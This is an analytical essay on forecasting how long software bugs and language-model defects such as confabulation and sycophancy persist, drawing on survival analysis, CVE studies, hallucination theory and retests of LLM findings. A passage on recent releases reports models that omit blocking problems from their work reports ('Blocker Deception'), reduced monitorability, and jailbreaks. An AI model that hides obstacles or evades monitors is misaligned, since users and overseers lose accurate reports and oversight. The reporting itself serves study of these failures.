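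Their numbers on speed are less clear than their conclusion. The correlation between reputation and average repair time was almost zero for Firefox, but 0.33 for Thunderbird and 0.48 for Eclipse. In those last two projects, reporters with better reputations tended to wait longer, perhaps because they reported harder bugs. Part of the disagreement with Guo and colleagues may come from comparing the likelihood of a repair with the time it takes, since a bug can be very likely to get fixed and still take a long time.

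Bhattacharya and Neamtiu also tested four other facts about a bug: its severity, the number of developers involved, the number of attached patches, and its dependence on other bugs. Together these explained between 30% and 50% of the variation in repair time. The number of developers was the strongest of the four, but a forecaster doesn't know it when the report arrives. It may also be partly a result of a long repair, since a bug that stays open for years has more time to attract developers.

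Özkan and colleagues found much larger differences among the ten people who reported the most bugs to ONAP. For the most urgent bugs, the longest median repair time for any of these reporters was 15 times the shortest. For the next level of urgency, it was 35 times the shortest. These differences could be due to the part of the system each person works on rather than to reputation. Knowing who is involved may well improve a forecast within one project, but there is no general rule about reputation to apply elsewhere.

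### How long security flaws last

Security flaws are easier to follow across projects because many have an identifier in a public catalogue called *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures*, or CVE. In *The Secret Life of CVEs*, Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2023) searched 173 million code repositories for changes that mentioned one of these identifiers. For each flaw in each project, they counted the days from the flaw's publication, or from the first change that mentioned it if that came earlier, to the last such change. The median was 34 days, and a flaw had a 20% chance of still being unresolved after 150 days.

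However, they kept only the 62,800 of 97,700 cases that had a fix within a year of publication. Programmers had fixed about 50,200 of these by day 150, which is just over half of the original 97,700. If all the excluded cases took more than a year, the median for the whole set would be almost 150 days instead of 34.

No single factor predicted repair time well. Przymus and colleagues measured this with Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when a factor doesn't help predict which of two flaws will last longer. The strongest factors scored about 0.10, which is roughly like guessing correctly 55% of the time instead of 50%. One of them was how regularly people worked on the project. The median repair time was 25 days in active projects and 64 days in less active ones, but repair times in the two groups overlapped heavily.

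The median is very different for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) followed 6,464 flaws across six kernel versions that developers maintain for years, and found a median lifetime of 1,976 days, or about 5.4 years.

Much of the difference comes from when each study starts counting. The kernel study counts from the change that introduced the flaw, which may be years before anyone notices it. Once developers confirm a security flaw, they typically write, check and merge a repair within hours or days. Half of the repairs add no more than four lines of code. The median of 5.4 years therefore mostly measures how long flaws go unnoticed, and is a poor guide to how long a known defect takes to fix.

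A flaw's severity did not predict its lifetime. Flaws rated "critical" had a median lifetime of 2,115 days, compared with 1,562 for those rated "low", and Somers' D was about −0.01. Developers may still take severity into account, since a high score can't speed up a repair before anyone has found the flaw. The scores also varied little, because outside organisations assign them and more than 95% of the flaws shared the same main characteristics. In the earlier CVE study, which measured time from around publication, critical flaws were fixed faster, but the effect was tiny.

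The priority a team gives a bug may predict its fix time better than an outsider's score. ONAP developers generally fixed bugs with the highest priority faster than those one level below. That makes sense, because a priority is partly a decision about what to work on first.

The kernel study found a modest effect of the version's age, with a median of 1,112 days in the newest version and 2,677 in the oldest. Some of this difference may come from how Przymus and colleagues built the data. The oldest version, 5.4, came out in 2019, so most flaws in it are at least that old, while the newest, from 2024, also contains recent ones. They also excluded cases without a recorded fix date, although their method could have treated unfixed flaws as censored.

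### Counting repairs instead of days

Another weakness of calendar time is that programmers don't do the same amount of work every month. Suppose a project starts the year with a stock of old bugs. In January its programmers make 40 repairs, 8 of them to old bugs. In February half the team is away, and the rest make 10 repairs, 2 of them to old bugs. One repair in five goes to an old bug in both months, but the monthly number of such repairs falls by three quarters, which could be mistaken for a sign that the team is running out of old bugs.

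Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *PROBE*, which tests whether AI coding agents find the same bugs that human maintainers fix. They took 20 open-source projects as they stood on January 1, 2025, and identified 2,457 existing bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. To estimate how many more of the old bugs maintainers would fix later, they needed to know whether these fixes were becoming rarer. The monthly total of bug-fixing changes ranged from 175 to 378.

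Paina and colleagues measured time in bug-fixing *commits*, a commit being a saved change to the code. Each project's clock moves forward by one with every such commit, whether the bug is old or new. This separates a real decline in repairs to old bugs from a month with little bug fixing of any kind. It does not correct for difficulty, since a one-line repair and a month-long redesign can each count as one commit. To turn the result into a date, a forecaster also has to predict how often the maintainers will make such commits. Paina and colleagues assumed that the current pace would continue.

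They fitted three curves to 17 of the projects. The exponential curve has a constant hazard rate, so an old bug is as likely to be fixed in a given period as a new one. The Weibull curve allows the rate to rise or fall steadily, and the lognormal curve allows a much longer tail of slow repairs. To test the curves, they fitted each one to the first half of the data and used it to estimate the number of repairs in the second half. The actual number was 1,049. They then used all the data to estimate how many of the old bugs maintainers would fix within longer periods.

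| Curve | Estimate for the second half | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | With no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 928 | 5,195 | 7,197 | 13,030 |
| Weibull | 957 | 5,326 | 7,471 | 15,089 |
| Lognormal | 1,008 | 5,884 | 9,389 | 747,859 |

The test was easier than a real forecast, because the calculation already included the total number of repairs in each project and only had to divide them between the two halves. All three curves did reasonably well, and their estimates for the next five years are roughly the same, but with no time limit the highest estimate is 57 times the lowest. The lognormal curve was the most accurate in the test, but its median time to repair is about 6 million bug-fixing commits. The busiest of the 20 projects made 979 in 18 months, and at that rate it would take about 9,000 years to make 6 million. As with the growth models, a good fit to the existing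 data does little to help choose between long-range forecasts.

### What could carry over to language models

Repair times vary widely in so many different software projects that they are likely to vary widely for language model defects too. A forecast for such a defect should therefore give probabilities for a range of dates, because nobody has predicted repair times precisely enough to justify a single date, even for ordinary bugs.

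The attention an issue gets probably also affects how long it takes to resolve. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (Alam, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies 11,762 issues from Galaxy, a system scientists use to run analyses, and treats the open ones as right-censored. At any given age, maintainers resolved open issues with a milestone (a planned target such as a release) at 1.65 times the rate of those without one. This figure is called a *hazard ratio*, and it was 1.35 for issues with an assigned developer. Assigning a milestone may not speed up the work, though, since maintainers might give milestones to the issues they already expect to finish.

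Many real bugs get no attention. Paina and colleagues estimate that more than two thirds of the valid bugs that AI agents found would remain unfixed for at least ten years at the maintainers' current pace. Large companies are working on both confabulation and sycophancy, so data that include thousands of neglected bugs could make the forecast for these two failures too pessimistic.

How easy a bug is to fix also matters, and that depends partly on whether programmers can see the problem. In Galaxy, issues that mentioned an error had a hazard ratio of 1.21. *BuggyMLE* (2026) tests how well AI agents repair bugs in machine-learning code. Some of the bugs lower the score that the agent sees while it works, and others are silent. One silent bug left that score at 0.953 while the score on the final test fell to 0.017. All ten models fixed silent bugs less often than visible ones. The experiment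 measured success rather than time, but a bug that a developer's usual tests miss will probably also last longer. Invented facts that look just like real ones could be hard to fix for the same reason.

A bug's age also changes how soon a fix is likely. Suppose a team has 100 new bugs. Eighty are easy, with a 50% chance of being fixed each week, and 20 are hard, with a 2% chance. The average chance at first is about 40% a week. After ten weeks, almost all the easy bugs are gone and about 16 hard ones remain, so the average has fallen to about 2%, even though no bug has become harder to fix. A new bug has a better than even chance of being fixed within two weeks, but one that is still open after ten weeks has only about an even chance of being fixed in the next 34.

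A survival curve can account for this. The chance that a bug of age t will remain open for a further time s is S(t + s)/S(t). In the five-bug example, a new bug has a 30% chance of still being open after week 9, but for a bug that is already six weeks old the chance is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. A forecast for confabulation should likewise be based on how much longer other defects took to fix after they had already lasted for years. The chance of fixing an old defect can also rise suddenly if someone discovers its cause, which a curve based on other bugs can't predict.

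## Do the assumptions of these tools hold for language models?

A growth model or a survival curve can forecast a repair only if its assumptions roughly hold for the defect. The assumptions are that faults can be counted, and that each repair removes one without disturbing the rest of the program or adding a new fault. They are also that people keep using the program in much the same way, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that the program is still the same program after an update.

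These assumptions don't fully hold even for ordinary software, and engineers such as Wood have found ways to adjust for that. Some of the assumptions hold much less well for language models, although the software that runs the models is fairly ordinary.

### Faults that can be counted

An engineer can subtract one fault after every repair only by knowing when two failures have the same cause. Engineers can often tell this for the software around a model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 705 failures that users reported while running or adapting DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models on their own machines.

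Crashes made up 61% of the failures. More than half came from problems with the user's software or hardware, such as the wrong version of a library or a graphics chip without enough memory. One user tried to load a model saved for two chips onto a single chip. Faults like these can be traced to a specific place, and whoever fixes one can check that the crash has stopped. Yu and colleagues did not measure how long the repairs took, but the causes are familiar enough that forecasting methods for ordinary bugs should work.

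Another 34% of the failures were wrong output, mostly garbled, repetitive or unfinished text rather than invented facts. Much of it also had an ordinary cause. In 41 of the 239 cases, the fault was in the code that converts text into the pieces a model reads.

Wrong output made up a larger share of the reports for newer models. It rose from 21% to 40% between Qwen and Qwen2.5, and from 14% to 29% between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Yu and colleagues conclude that users run into subtler problems once developers have solved the crashes. The number of wrong-output reports also rose for Qwen, from about 51 to 99, but it fell by about a third for Llama because total Llama reports dropped by 68%.

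Confabulation is harder to count, because every fact the model hasn't learned could be treated as a separate fault, and nobody could list them all. We can still estimate how much is missing, using a theory of why models confabulate.

### Why a model makes things up

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts, although models like this one rarely misspell a word.

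Spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the work, illustrates the difference with pet photos. Given millions of labelled photos, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm can learn to predict a pet's birthday from its photo.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by connecting generating statements to classifying them. The classification task is to identify the valid statements in a set where half are valid ones from the training data and half are false ones drawn at random from all plausible falsehoods. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It classifies a statement as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods.

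The model can misclassify a statement in two ways, and each leads to false output:

- It can give a falsehood a probability above the threshold. It will then generate that falsehood more often than once in |E| statements.
- It can give a valid statement a probability below the threshold. If such statements make up 10% of the training text, a model that matches the text well must also draw about 10% of its output from below the threshold. The valid statements there can't account for much of it, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability. Nearly all of that 10% must be false.

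Adding the two together gives

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ (delta), measures *miscalibration*. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

For birthdays, each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the model misclassifies 10% of the statements and δ is zero, at least 19.5% of its answers will be false.

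The theorem is informative only if δ is small, and pre-training tends to make it small. Pre-training penalises a model for giving a low probability to text that occurs in the training data. If δ were large, the model could reduce its penalty just by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down, so training should already have made that change. The result doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time or on a particular kind of network. It does assume that the training data contain no errors, and errors in real data would probably lead the model to make more errors.

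### Facts that appear only once

How often a model misclassifies facts depends on how often it has seen them. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much is missing from a sample. If 200 out of 1,000 mentions of birthdays are about people who appear only once, the chance that the next mention will be about someone new is roughly 200/1,000, or 20%.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts that follow no pattern. Let s be the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples that are the only mention of their fact. With at least 99% probability,

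error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and no miscalibration, a model must give false answers at least 19% of the time. With a million examples, the third term is much larger and the lower bound falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a well-calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact with a billion examples.

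The singleton rate is the closest equivalent for confabulation to the N faults of the Jelinski-Moranda model, but unlike the number of remaining faults, it doesn't necessarily fall with each fix. If a developer added an archive of obituaries to the training data, some facts that had appeared once would now appear twice. The archive would also contain people whom no other text mentions, so the singleton rate could go up or down.

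Other confabulations have causes that developers can remove. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". One likely reason is that models read text in chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spells out the word and correctly counts one.

Many language models of the 1980s had a more basic limit because they predicted each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", which doesn't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half the sentences begin with "she" and half with "he", the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A growth curve fitted to those models' errors would have levelled off far above zero. Later models solved the problem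 by using the whole sentence.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to *base models*, which have been through pre-training but not post-training. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is inevitable only for these. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never confabulate, though it would be a poor chatbot. In terms of the formula, it avoids errors by having a large δ.

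The proof shows that a base model that fits its data well must make errors, but post-training can teach a model to abstain, so the proof doesn't show that ChatGPT must confabulate. OpenAI says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because nobody can find the answers to some questions, but that hallucinations are not inevitable.

Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations partly on the way people score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, since even a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

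They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model gains by answering only when it is confident enough. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of one point, and 90% means nine. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of two, but the formula gives three.)

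The rule would make a large difference to the two small OpenAI models whose SimpleQA results showed the effect of abstention. Per 100 questions, their scores would be:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | GPT-5's smaller reasoning model | o4-mini, the model before it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 24 |
| 1 point (50% threshold) | −4 | −51 |
| 3 points (75% threshold) | −56 | −201 |

The older model scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty, but a penalty of a twentieth of a point is enough to put the newer one ahead. With a penalty of one point, even the newer model would have scored higher by never answering. These scores are hypothetical, since nobody told the models about a penalty, and they might have abstained more often if told.

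The mathematics of the scoring rule is simple and correct, but it is less certain that benchmark scoring explains why models still confabulate. Kalai and colleagues argue that it does, but they don't test this by training models under different scoring rules. Three of the four work at OpenAI, which has some interest in blaming the benchmarks. Developers can also reward abstention in their own training, however public benchmarks score it, and the newer model's results suggest that OpenAI had already begun to do so.

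### Whether there is a date to forecast

The failure will never count as fixed if the criterion requires a model to answer every question correctly, because some questions can't be answered, such as who won a chess tournament that left no record. If the criterion allows the model to abstain, whether and when the failure is fixed depends on how many correct answers are still required.

One criterion is false answers to fewer than 0.1% of questions, with no loss of correct ones. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly, so a successor that met this criterion would have to be right on at least 99.6% of the questions it attempted. GPT-5's smaller model was right on 46% of those it attempted.

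The theorem doesn't rule out a model that declines questions it can't answer. Such a model doesn't need to learn more facts, only to identify which questions it can answer, and OpenAI suggests that this can take much less computation than being accurate. For example, a small model with no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. But the theorem doesn't cover how quickly models are getting better at this, so it can't be used to forecast when the problem will be fixed.

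A survival curve can allow for defects that nobody ever fixes by levelling off above zero. But after five years, a defect that will never be fixed looks the same as one that will take 20 years to fix. A change in how developers reward guessing could also bring a sudden advance that a survival curve can't predict.

### Repairs that stay in one place

Fixing how a billing program prints dates doesn't usually change how it adds up the bill. In a language model, the same weights contribute to every answer, so training that changes one behaviour can change others. OpenAI's reward for a nerdy style led its model to mention goblins even in conversations where nobody had chosen that style.

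Even teaching a model facts can make it hallucinate more. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucination and then increased it. They also reproduce calibration charts for GPT-4, which show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but matched it less well afterwards. A model that is meant to abstain needs to judge how likely it is to be right.

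The lack of separation is also an advantage, because one improvement may fix several failures. A model that learns to recognise when it is guessing may stop inventing birthdays, court cases and drug doses at the same time, whereas someone repairing an accounts program has to fix the dates and the totals separately. Progress could therefore come in a few large jumps. Growth models assume many small repairs, and a smooth curve fitted to three or four jumps is little help in predicting the next one.

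Workarounds are more likely than retraining to change only the behavior they target. For example, an instruction not to mention goblins has little effect on a model's arithmetic. Growth models may therefore suit a long list of such instructions and filters better than they suit retraining, but they would then forecast how quickly a company suppresses failures without fixing the underlying model.

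### Repairs that add new faults

A new model can be worse in one way even if it is better in most others. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it ran a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reported that the new model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that the new model had lower monitorability, which is roughly how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes as it works.

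The next release, in November, brought a failure closer to confabulation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. For example, a model asked to summarise five reports when one file is missing would mislead the user, without inventing anything, if it summarised four and didn't mention the fifth. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception".

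OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. This is another workaround, so the tendency may remain when people use the models elsewhere. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) reports that developers also complained of more hallucination, but it appeared within hours of the launch, and first impressions are weak evidence of a higher rate.

Growth models with imperfect debugging can allow for repairs that fail, and a more elaborate model can allow for repairs that add faults. But each addition needs another parameter, which a forecaster must estimate from only a few releases. A better defence is *regression testing*, which means running old tests on each new version. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, using *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) that it had found in earlier testing. Such tests can catch a known failure that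 returns, but they help less with failures nobody has thought to test for.

Regressions matter most when a criterion requires a fix to last. Suppose each update has a 10% chance of bringing a failure back. The chance that the failure does not return in five updates, the number GPT-4o had in a year, is 0.9^5, or about 59%. A developer who fixed the problem would still have a 41% chance of missing the criterion.

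### Use that stays the same

The number and kind of failures depend on what people ask a model to do. *HIP-LLM*, the method in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, accounts for this by taking the operational profile as an input. Its other inputs are the number of test tasks the model completed correctly in each category and a range of prior beliefs about the model's reliability. It outputs lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model will complete the next n tasks without a failure.

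The range of beliefs matters most when there are few test results. In a simplified version of the calculation, an assessor believes a model succeeds on 80 to 90% of tasks and gives this belief the weight of 30 to 100 test results. If the model then gets 70 out of 100 tasks right, the combined estimate is between 72% and 80%. If it gets 7,000 out of 10,000 right, the range narrows to between 70.0% and 70.2%. The full method also uses results in one category, such as basic Python, to help estimate performance in a related one, such as data science.

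One experiment shows how much the profile can matter. GPT-4o got 91% right on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55% on RACE-H, a set of high-school reading questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90% and 84%. GPT-4o's expected success rate is about 87% if 90% of the questions come from BoolQ and the rest from RACE-H, but about 59% if those shares are reversed. Its failure rate triples without any change in the model, and its chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly falls from about one in four to one in 200. Claude's success rate falls only from 89% to 85%.

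A wrong profile, meaning the wrong assumed mix of tasks, can still throw off HIP-LLM's estimates. In a simulation where the true success rate was 58.6%, HIP-LLM was given few test results and the wrong mix. Its central estimates ranged from 57.1% to 57.5%, while a much simpler method gave 57.3%. Knowing the real mix would have improved the estimate more than choosing HIP-LLM over the simpler method.

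Developers can best address this problem by measuring how people use their chatbots today, but they can't measure how people will use them on the forecast date of a fix. People who trust a new model more may ask it harder questions, so the failure rate they see could stay the same while the model improves. Yu and colleagues' data may show a related effect, since users can't complain about a model's answers until they get it to run.

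HIP-LLM describes one model at a time, so it can help decide whether that model meets a criterion but can't predict when a later model will.

### Failures that are independent

Most growth models assume that failures in separate periods are independent, and calculations of the sample size needed to show that a failure is rare assume that test results are independent. Repeated answers from a language model often aren't independent. For *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, the pseudonymous blogger NinjaHawk (2026) put 2,336 exam questions to Claude Opus 5.5 four times each. The model got about 93% right on the first attempt, and its four answers were either all right or all wrong on about 97% of the questions. If each attempt had been independent, with the same chance of success on every question, it would have got about 75% of the questions right all four times and almost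 none wrong all four times.

A developer who asks 500 questions 20 times each therefore has 10,000 answers, but closer to 500 pieces of evidence about how often the model fails. Likewise, if a million people ask a question that the model consistently gets wrong, they will produce about a million failures from one gap in its knowledge. A growth model that counted those failures separately would give a badly wrong estimate of how much was left to repair.

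Failures also cluster within a conversation. A model that invents a court case in its first answer may go on to invent a judge and a date to match. HIP-LLM avoids this problem by counting whole tasks rather than individual prompts, and by assuming that each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of the others. Its developers say it doesn't suit long contexts or agents, which carry out many steps and use earlier results in later ones. This is a serious restriction because people now use agents for work that takes hours.

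Statisticians can partly correct for this by grouping related results and calculating the margin of error from the differences between groups, which gives *clustered standard errors*. This stops a developer from overstating the evidence, but showing that a failure is rare then requires many different questions, and writing and checking those takes more work than repeating the same ones.

### A product that stays the same

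Wood's forecasts at Tandem each covered a single software release, and the program changed little over a week of testing. "ChatGPT", however, has been the name of many models, and behaviour can change greatly under one name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

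Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. They found that the March version tended to call numbers prime and the June version tended to call them composite, so the score had collapsed because the model's default guess had changed. When Chen and colleagues revised the test to also include composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The group's test of computer code had a similar weakness. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted this as a failure to produce runnable code. The model's behaviour had changed, and a program that relied on the old format would have broken, but it was harder to say whether the model had become less able.

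Many users still suspect that companies quietly make models worse after launch. NinjaHawk began testing Opus 5.5 about two and a half days after its release in September 2026, using 78 questions that the model got right only some of the time. The model's accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. None of these differences was statistically significant.

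This is good evidence against a large decline in answering such questions, but not against a small one. The test could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 percentage points or more between ten-day periods. In a separate check, NinjaHawk replaced Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 and couldn't reliably tell them apart by accuracy. Answer length distinguished them better, since the older model produced about 23% less text. In a review of 80 of the questions, eight seemed to have the wrong answer in the key and about 30 were ambiguous.

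Growth models don't fit a language model that stays the same either, because they describe a program that people are repairing. The language model's underlying failure rate doesn't change between updates, so there are very few points to fit a curve to. GPT-4o had five major updates in a year, and each could have been a change-point. The Goel-Okumoto model has two parameters to estimate, and the versions that allow for new faults or changes in testing have more.

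Developers have more data than this because they test many intermediate versions that they never release. A practical alternative for outsiders is to ask each new model the same questions and extrapolate from the scores. This doesn't require counting faults or assuming how developers fix them, but the questions have to remain a fair test as the models change.

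## How long have documented weaknesses lasted?

If a paper reported a weakness in 2023, researchers can also repeat its test on models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 to see when the weakness faded. Enough cases like this give a *base rate*, which is how often and how quickly such weaknesses have gone away. Forecasters can start from the base rate before knowing anything specific about the weakness they are forecasting.

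In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, all released between July 2024 and September 2026. The findings cover subjects from sycophancy and jailbreaks to long documents and cultural bias. The models vary in size, and some are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them.

### Measuring what is left of a finding

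The original papers measured different things, so Queen and Zou converted each result into a *relative effect size*, e. It is 1 when the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 when it is gone. One paper found that ChatGPT invented 55% of the references it supplied. A newer model that invents 22% of its references would have an e of 22/55, or 0.4.

A trend line fitted to each finding shows how e changes with a model's release date. If the line has fallen to 0.2 or below by September 30, 2026, the finding has *expired*. Otherwise it has weakened, persisted or strengthened, depending on how much of the effect remains on that date. An expired finding's life is the time from its publication to the estimated date when the line crossed 0.2.

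If the line falls straight from 0.8 in July 2024 to 0.1 in September 2026, it crosses 0.2 after about 22 months, in May 2026. If the paper came out in May 2024, the finding lasted two years.

One fifth of the original rate is a lenient threshold. For invented references it is 11%, so a model that made up one reference in nine would just meet it. To meet a threshold of 0.1%, the rate would have to fall by a factor of 550 instead of five. If the rate fell by the same proportion every month and took 16 months to reach one fifth of its original level, it would take more than five years to reach 0.1%.

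Queen and Zou also ran reproduction checks, which are needed whenever an old test is repeated because a change in the procedure can look like a change in the models. For example, if the new version words its questions more clearly, even the original model might pass. This is harder to check when the original model is no longer available, and *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that providers change and retire models at their own discretion, with zero to six months' notice.

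### What has gone and what remains

| Verdict in September 2026 | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters; overlooking facts in the middle of a long text; inventing references; abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Inventing names of software packages; hallucinating in niche subjects; giving in to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | With the three below, mostly matters of preference and judgement |
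| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Favouring its own output when acting as a judge; praise that follows the user's preference; picking "random" numbers unevenly |

Most of the expired findings described tasks that models couldn't do then but can do now. A few months earlier, Iacono (2026) proposed in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* that claims about what AI can and can't do go out of date especially easily, while a pattern of errors may persist even when the score changes. Iacono offered this as a guide for reporting and had not tested it, but it fits these results fairly well.

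The weakened group includes several limits that Queen and Zou call structural. One is the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned A is B may fail to work out that B is A. Another is difficulty with questions that require two facts in sequence, such as where a particular film's director was born.

The differences between subjects are small. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, as did six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception, for a combined rate of 55%. Of the other 30 findings, 11 (37%) expired. With groups of this size, the gap could easily be chance. Three of the ten findings about models that judge, review or rate work persisted or strengthened.

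Confabulation and sycophancy each appear in more than one row of the table, and neither has a single lifetime. The tendency to invent references has expired, but the tendency to invent software packages has only weakened. Models now rarely drop a correct answer just because a user objects, but their praise follows the user's preference more closely than it did in the original study.

### The case of the invented references

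The best-documented of these cases began in the first week of April 2023. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked the chatbot for short literature reviews on 42 topics, including the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They told it to act as an academic researcher, write about 2,000 words and cite at least five scholarly sources.

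They gave every topic to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which together produced 84 papers with 636 references. Then they looked for each reference in search engines, library catalogues and publishers' websites. They counted a reference as real if its title and author matched or nearly matched an actual work, even if the journal or year was wrong.

| Type of work cited | Invented by GPT-3.5 | Invented by GPT-4 |
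|---|---|---|
| All works | 55% of 222 | 18% of 414 |
| Articles | 73% of 128 | 18% of 255 |
| Books | 23% of 78 | 8% of 126 |
| Book chapters | 70% of 10 | 70% of 23 |

The 55% figure became well known, but GPT-4's relative effect size was 0.33, so two thirds of the weakness had already gone from that model five months before the paper came out. In August 2023, however, only subscribers paying $20 a month could use GPT-4, while anyone could use GPT-3.5 for free.

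The improvement looks smaller when measured by invented references per paper. GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many works per paper, so the average number of invented ones fell only from 2.9 to 1.8. There was no improvement for book chapters, although 33 chapters are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

Other tests from the period gave quite different rates. Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, asked three models to find the studies that human researchers had included in 11 medical reviews. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. The rate was 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Google's Bard. GPT-4's rate was therefore just over a quarter lower than GPT-3.5's, rather than two thirds lower.

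Drawing a trend line from one paper's GPT-3.5 result to another paper's result for a newer model would therefore be misleading. Queen and Zou avoided this by sending Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on the study, describes the best current models as "at or approaching zero".

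A fabrication rate near zero may still be above 0.1%. A model that invented none of 414 references, the number GPT-4 supplied in the original test, could have a true rate of up to about 0.7%. Real references can also contain errors. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a test of GPT-4o on three psychiatric disorders, examined 141 references to real works. The DOI, the permanent code that leads to an article online, was wrong in 36% of them, and the list of authors was wrong in 15%. Under Walters and Wilder's definition, a wrong DOI doesn't make a reference invented, but it won't lead the reader to the cited work.

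The number of invented references in scientific papers has been rising. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 hallucinated references. These were especially common in fields that adopted AI quickly and among small teams and early-career authors. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

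This is compatible with the improvement in the models. People wrote those papers with models from 2025 or earlier, and far more people were using AI than in 2023. If models invent references half as often but write three times as many, the number of invented references rises by 50%. Forecasting the harm from a defect therefore requires forecasting both how often the models will fail and how much people will use them.

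### Sixteen months or thirty-three?

Reports of the study have made these weaknesses seem shorter-lived than they are. Губайловский, in the Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, gives an average of about 16 months. The shortest-lived weakness, thinking too long about simple arithmetic, lasted about a month and a half. At the other extreme, the stereotyped description of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

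The 16-month average covers only the 22 findings that expired. Leaving out the other 28 is the same mistake as judging how long bugs last from the closed ones alone. According to a chart caption in the same report, about 60% of the weaknesses were still visible two years after publication. "Visible" presumably includes findings that had weakened without expiring. The chart is credited to Claude Opus 5.5, so the figure is worth checking against the others.

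We can turn 60% into a lifetime by assuming a constant hazard rate, h. The share that survives to age t is then

S(t) = e^(−ht)

Setting S(24) to 0.6 gives h = −ln(0.6)/24, or about 2.1% a month. The half-life, the age by which half the findings have expired, is

ln(2)/h ≈ 33 months

The average life under the same assumption is 1/h, or about 47 months, nearly three times the published 16.

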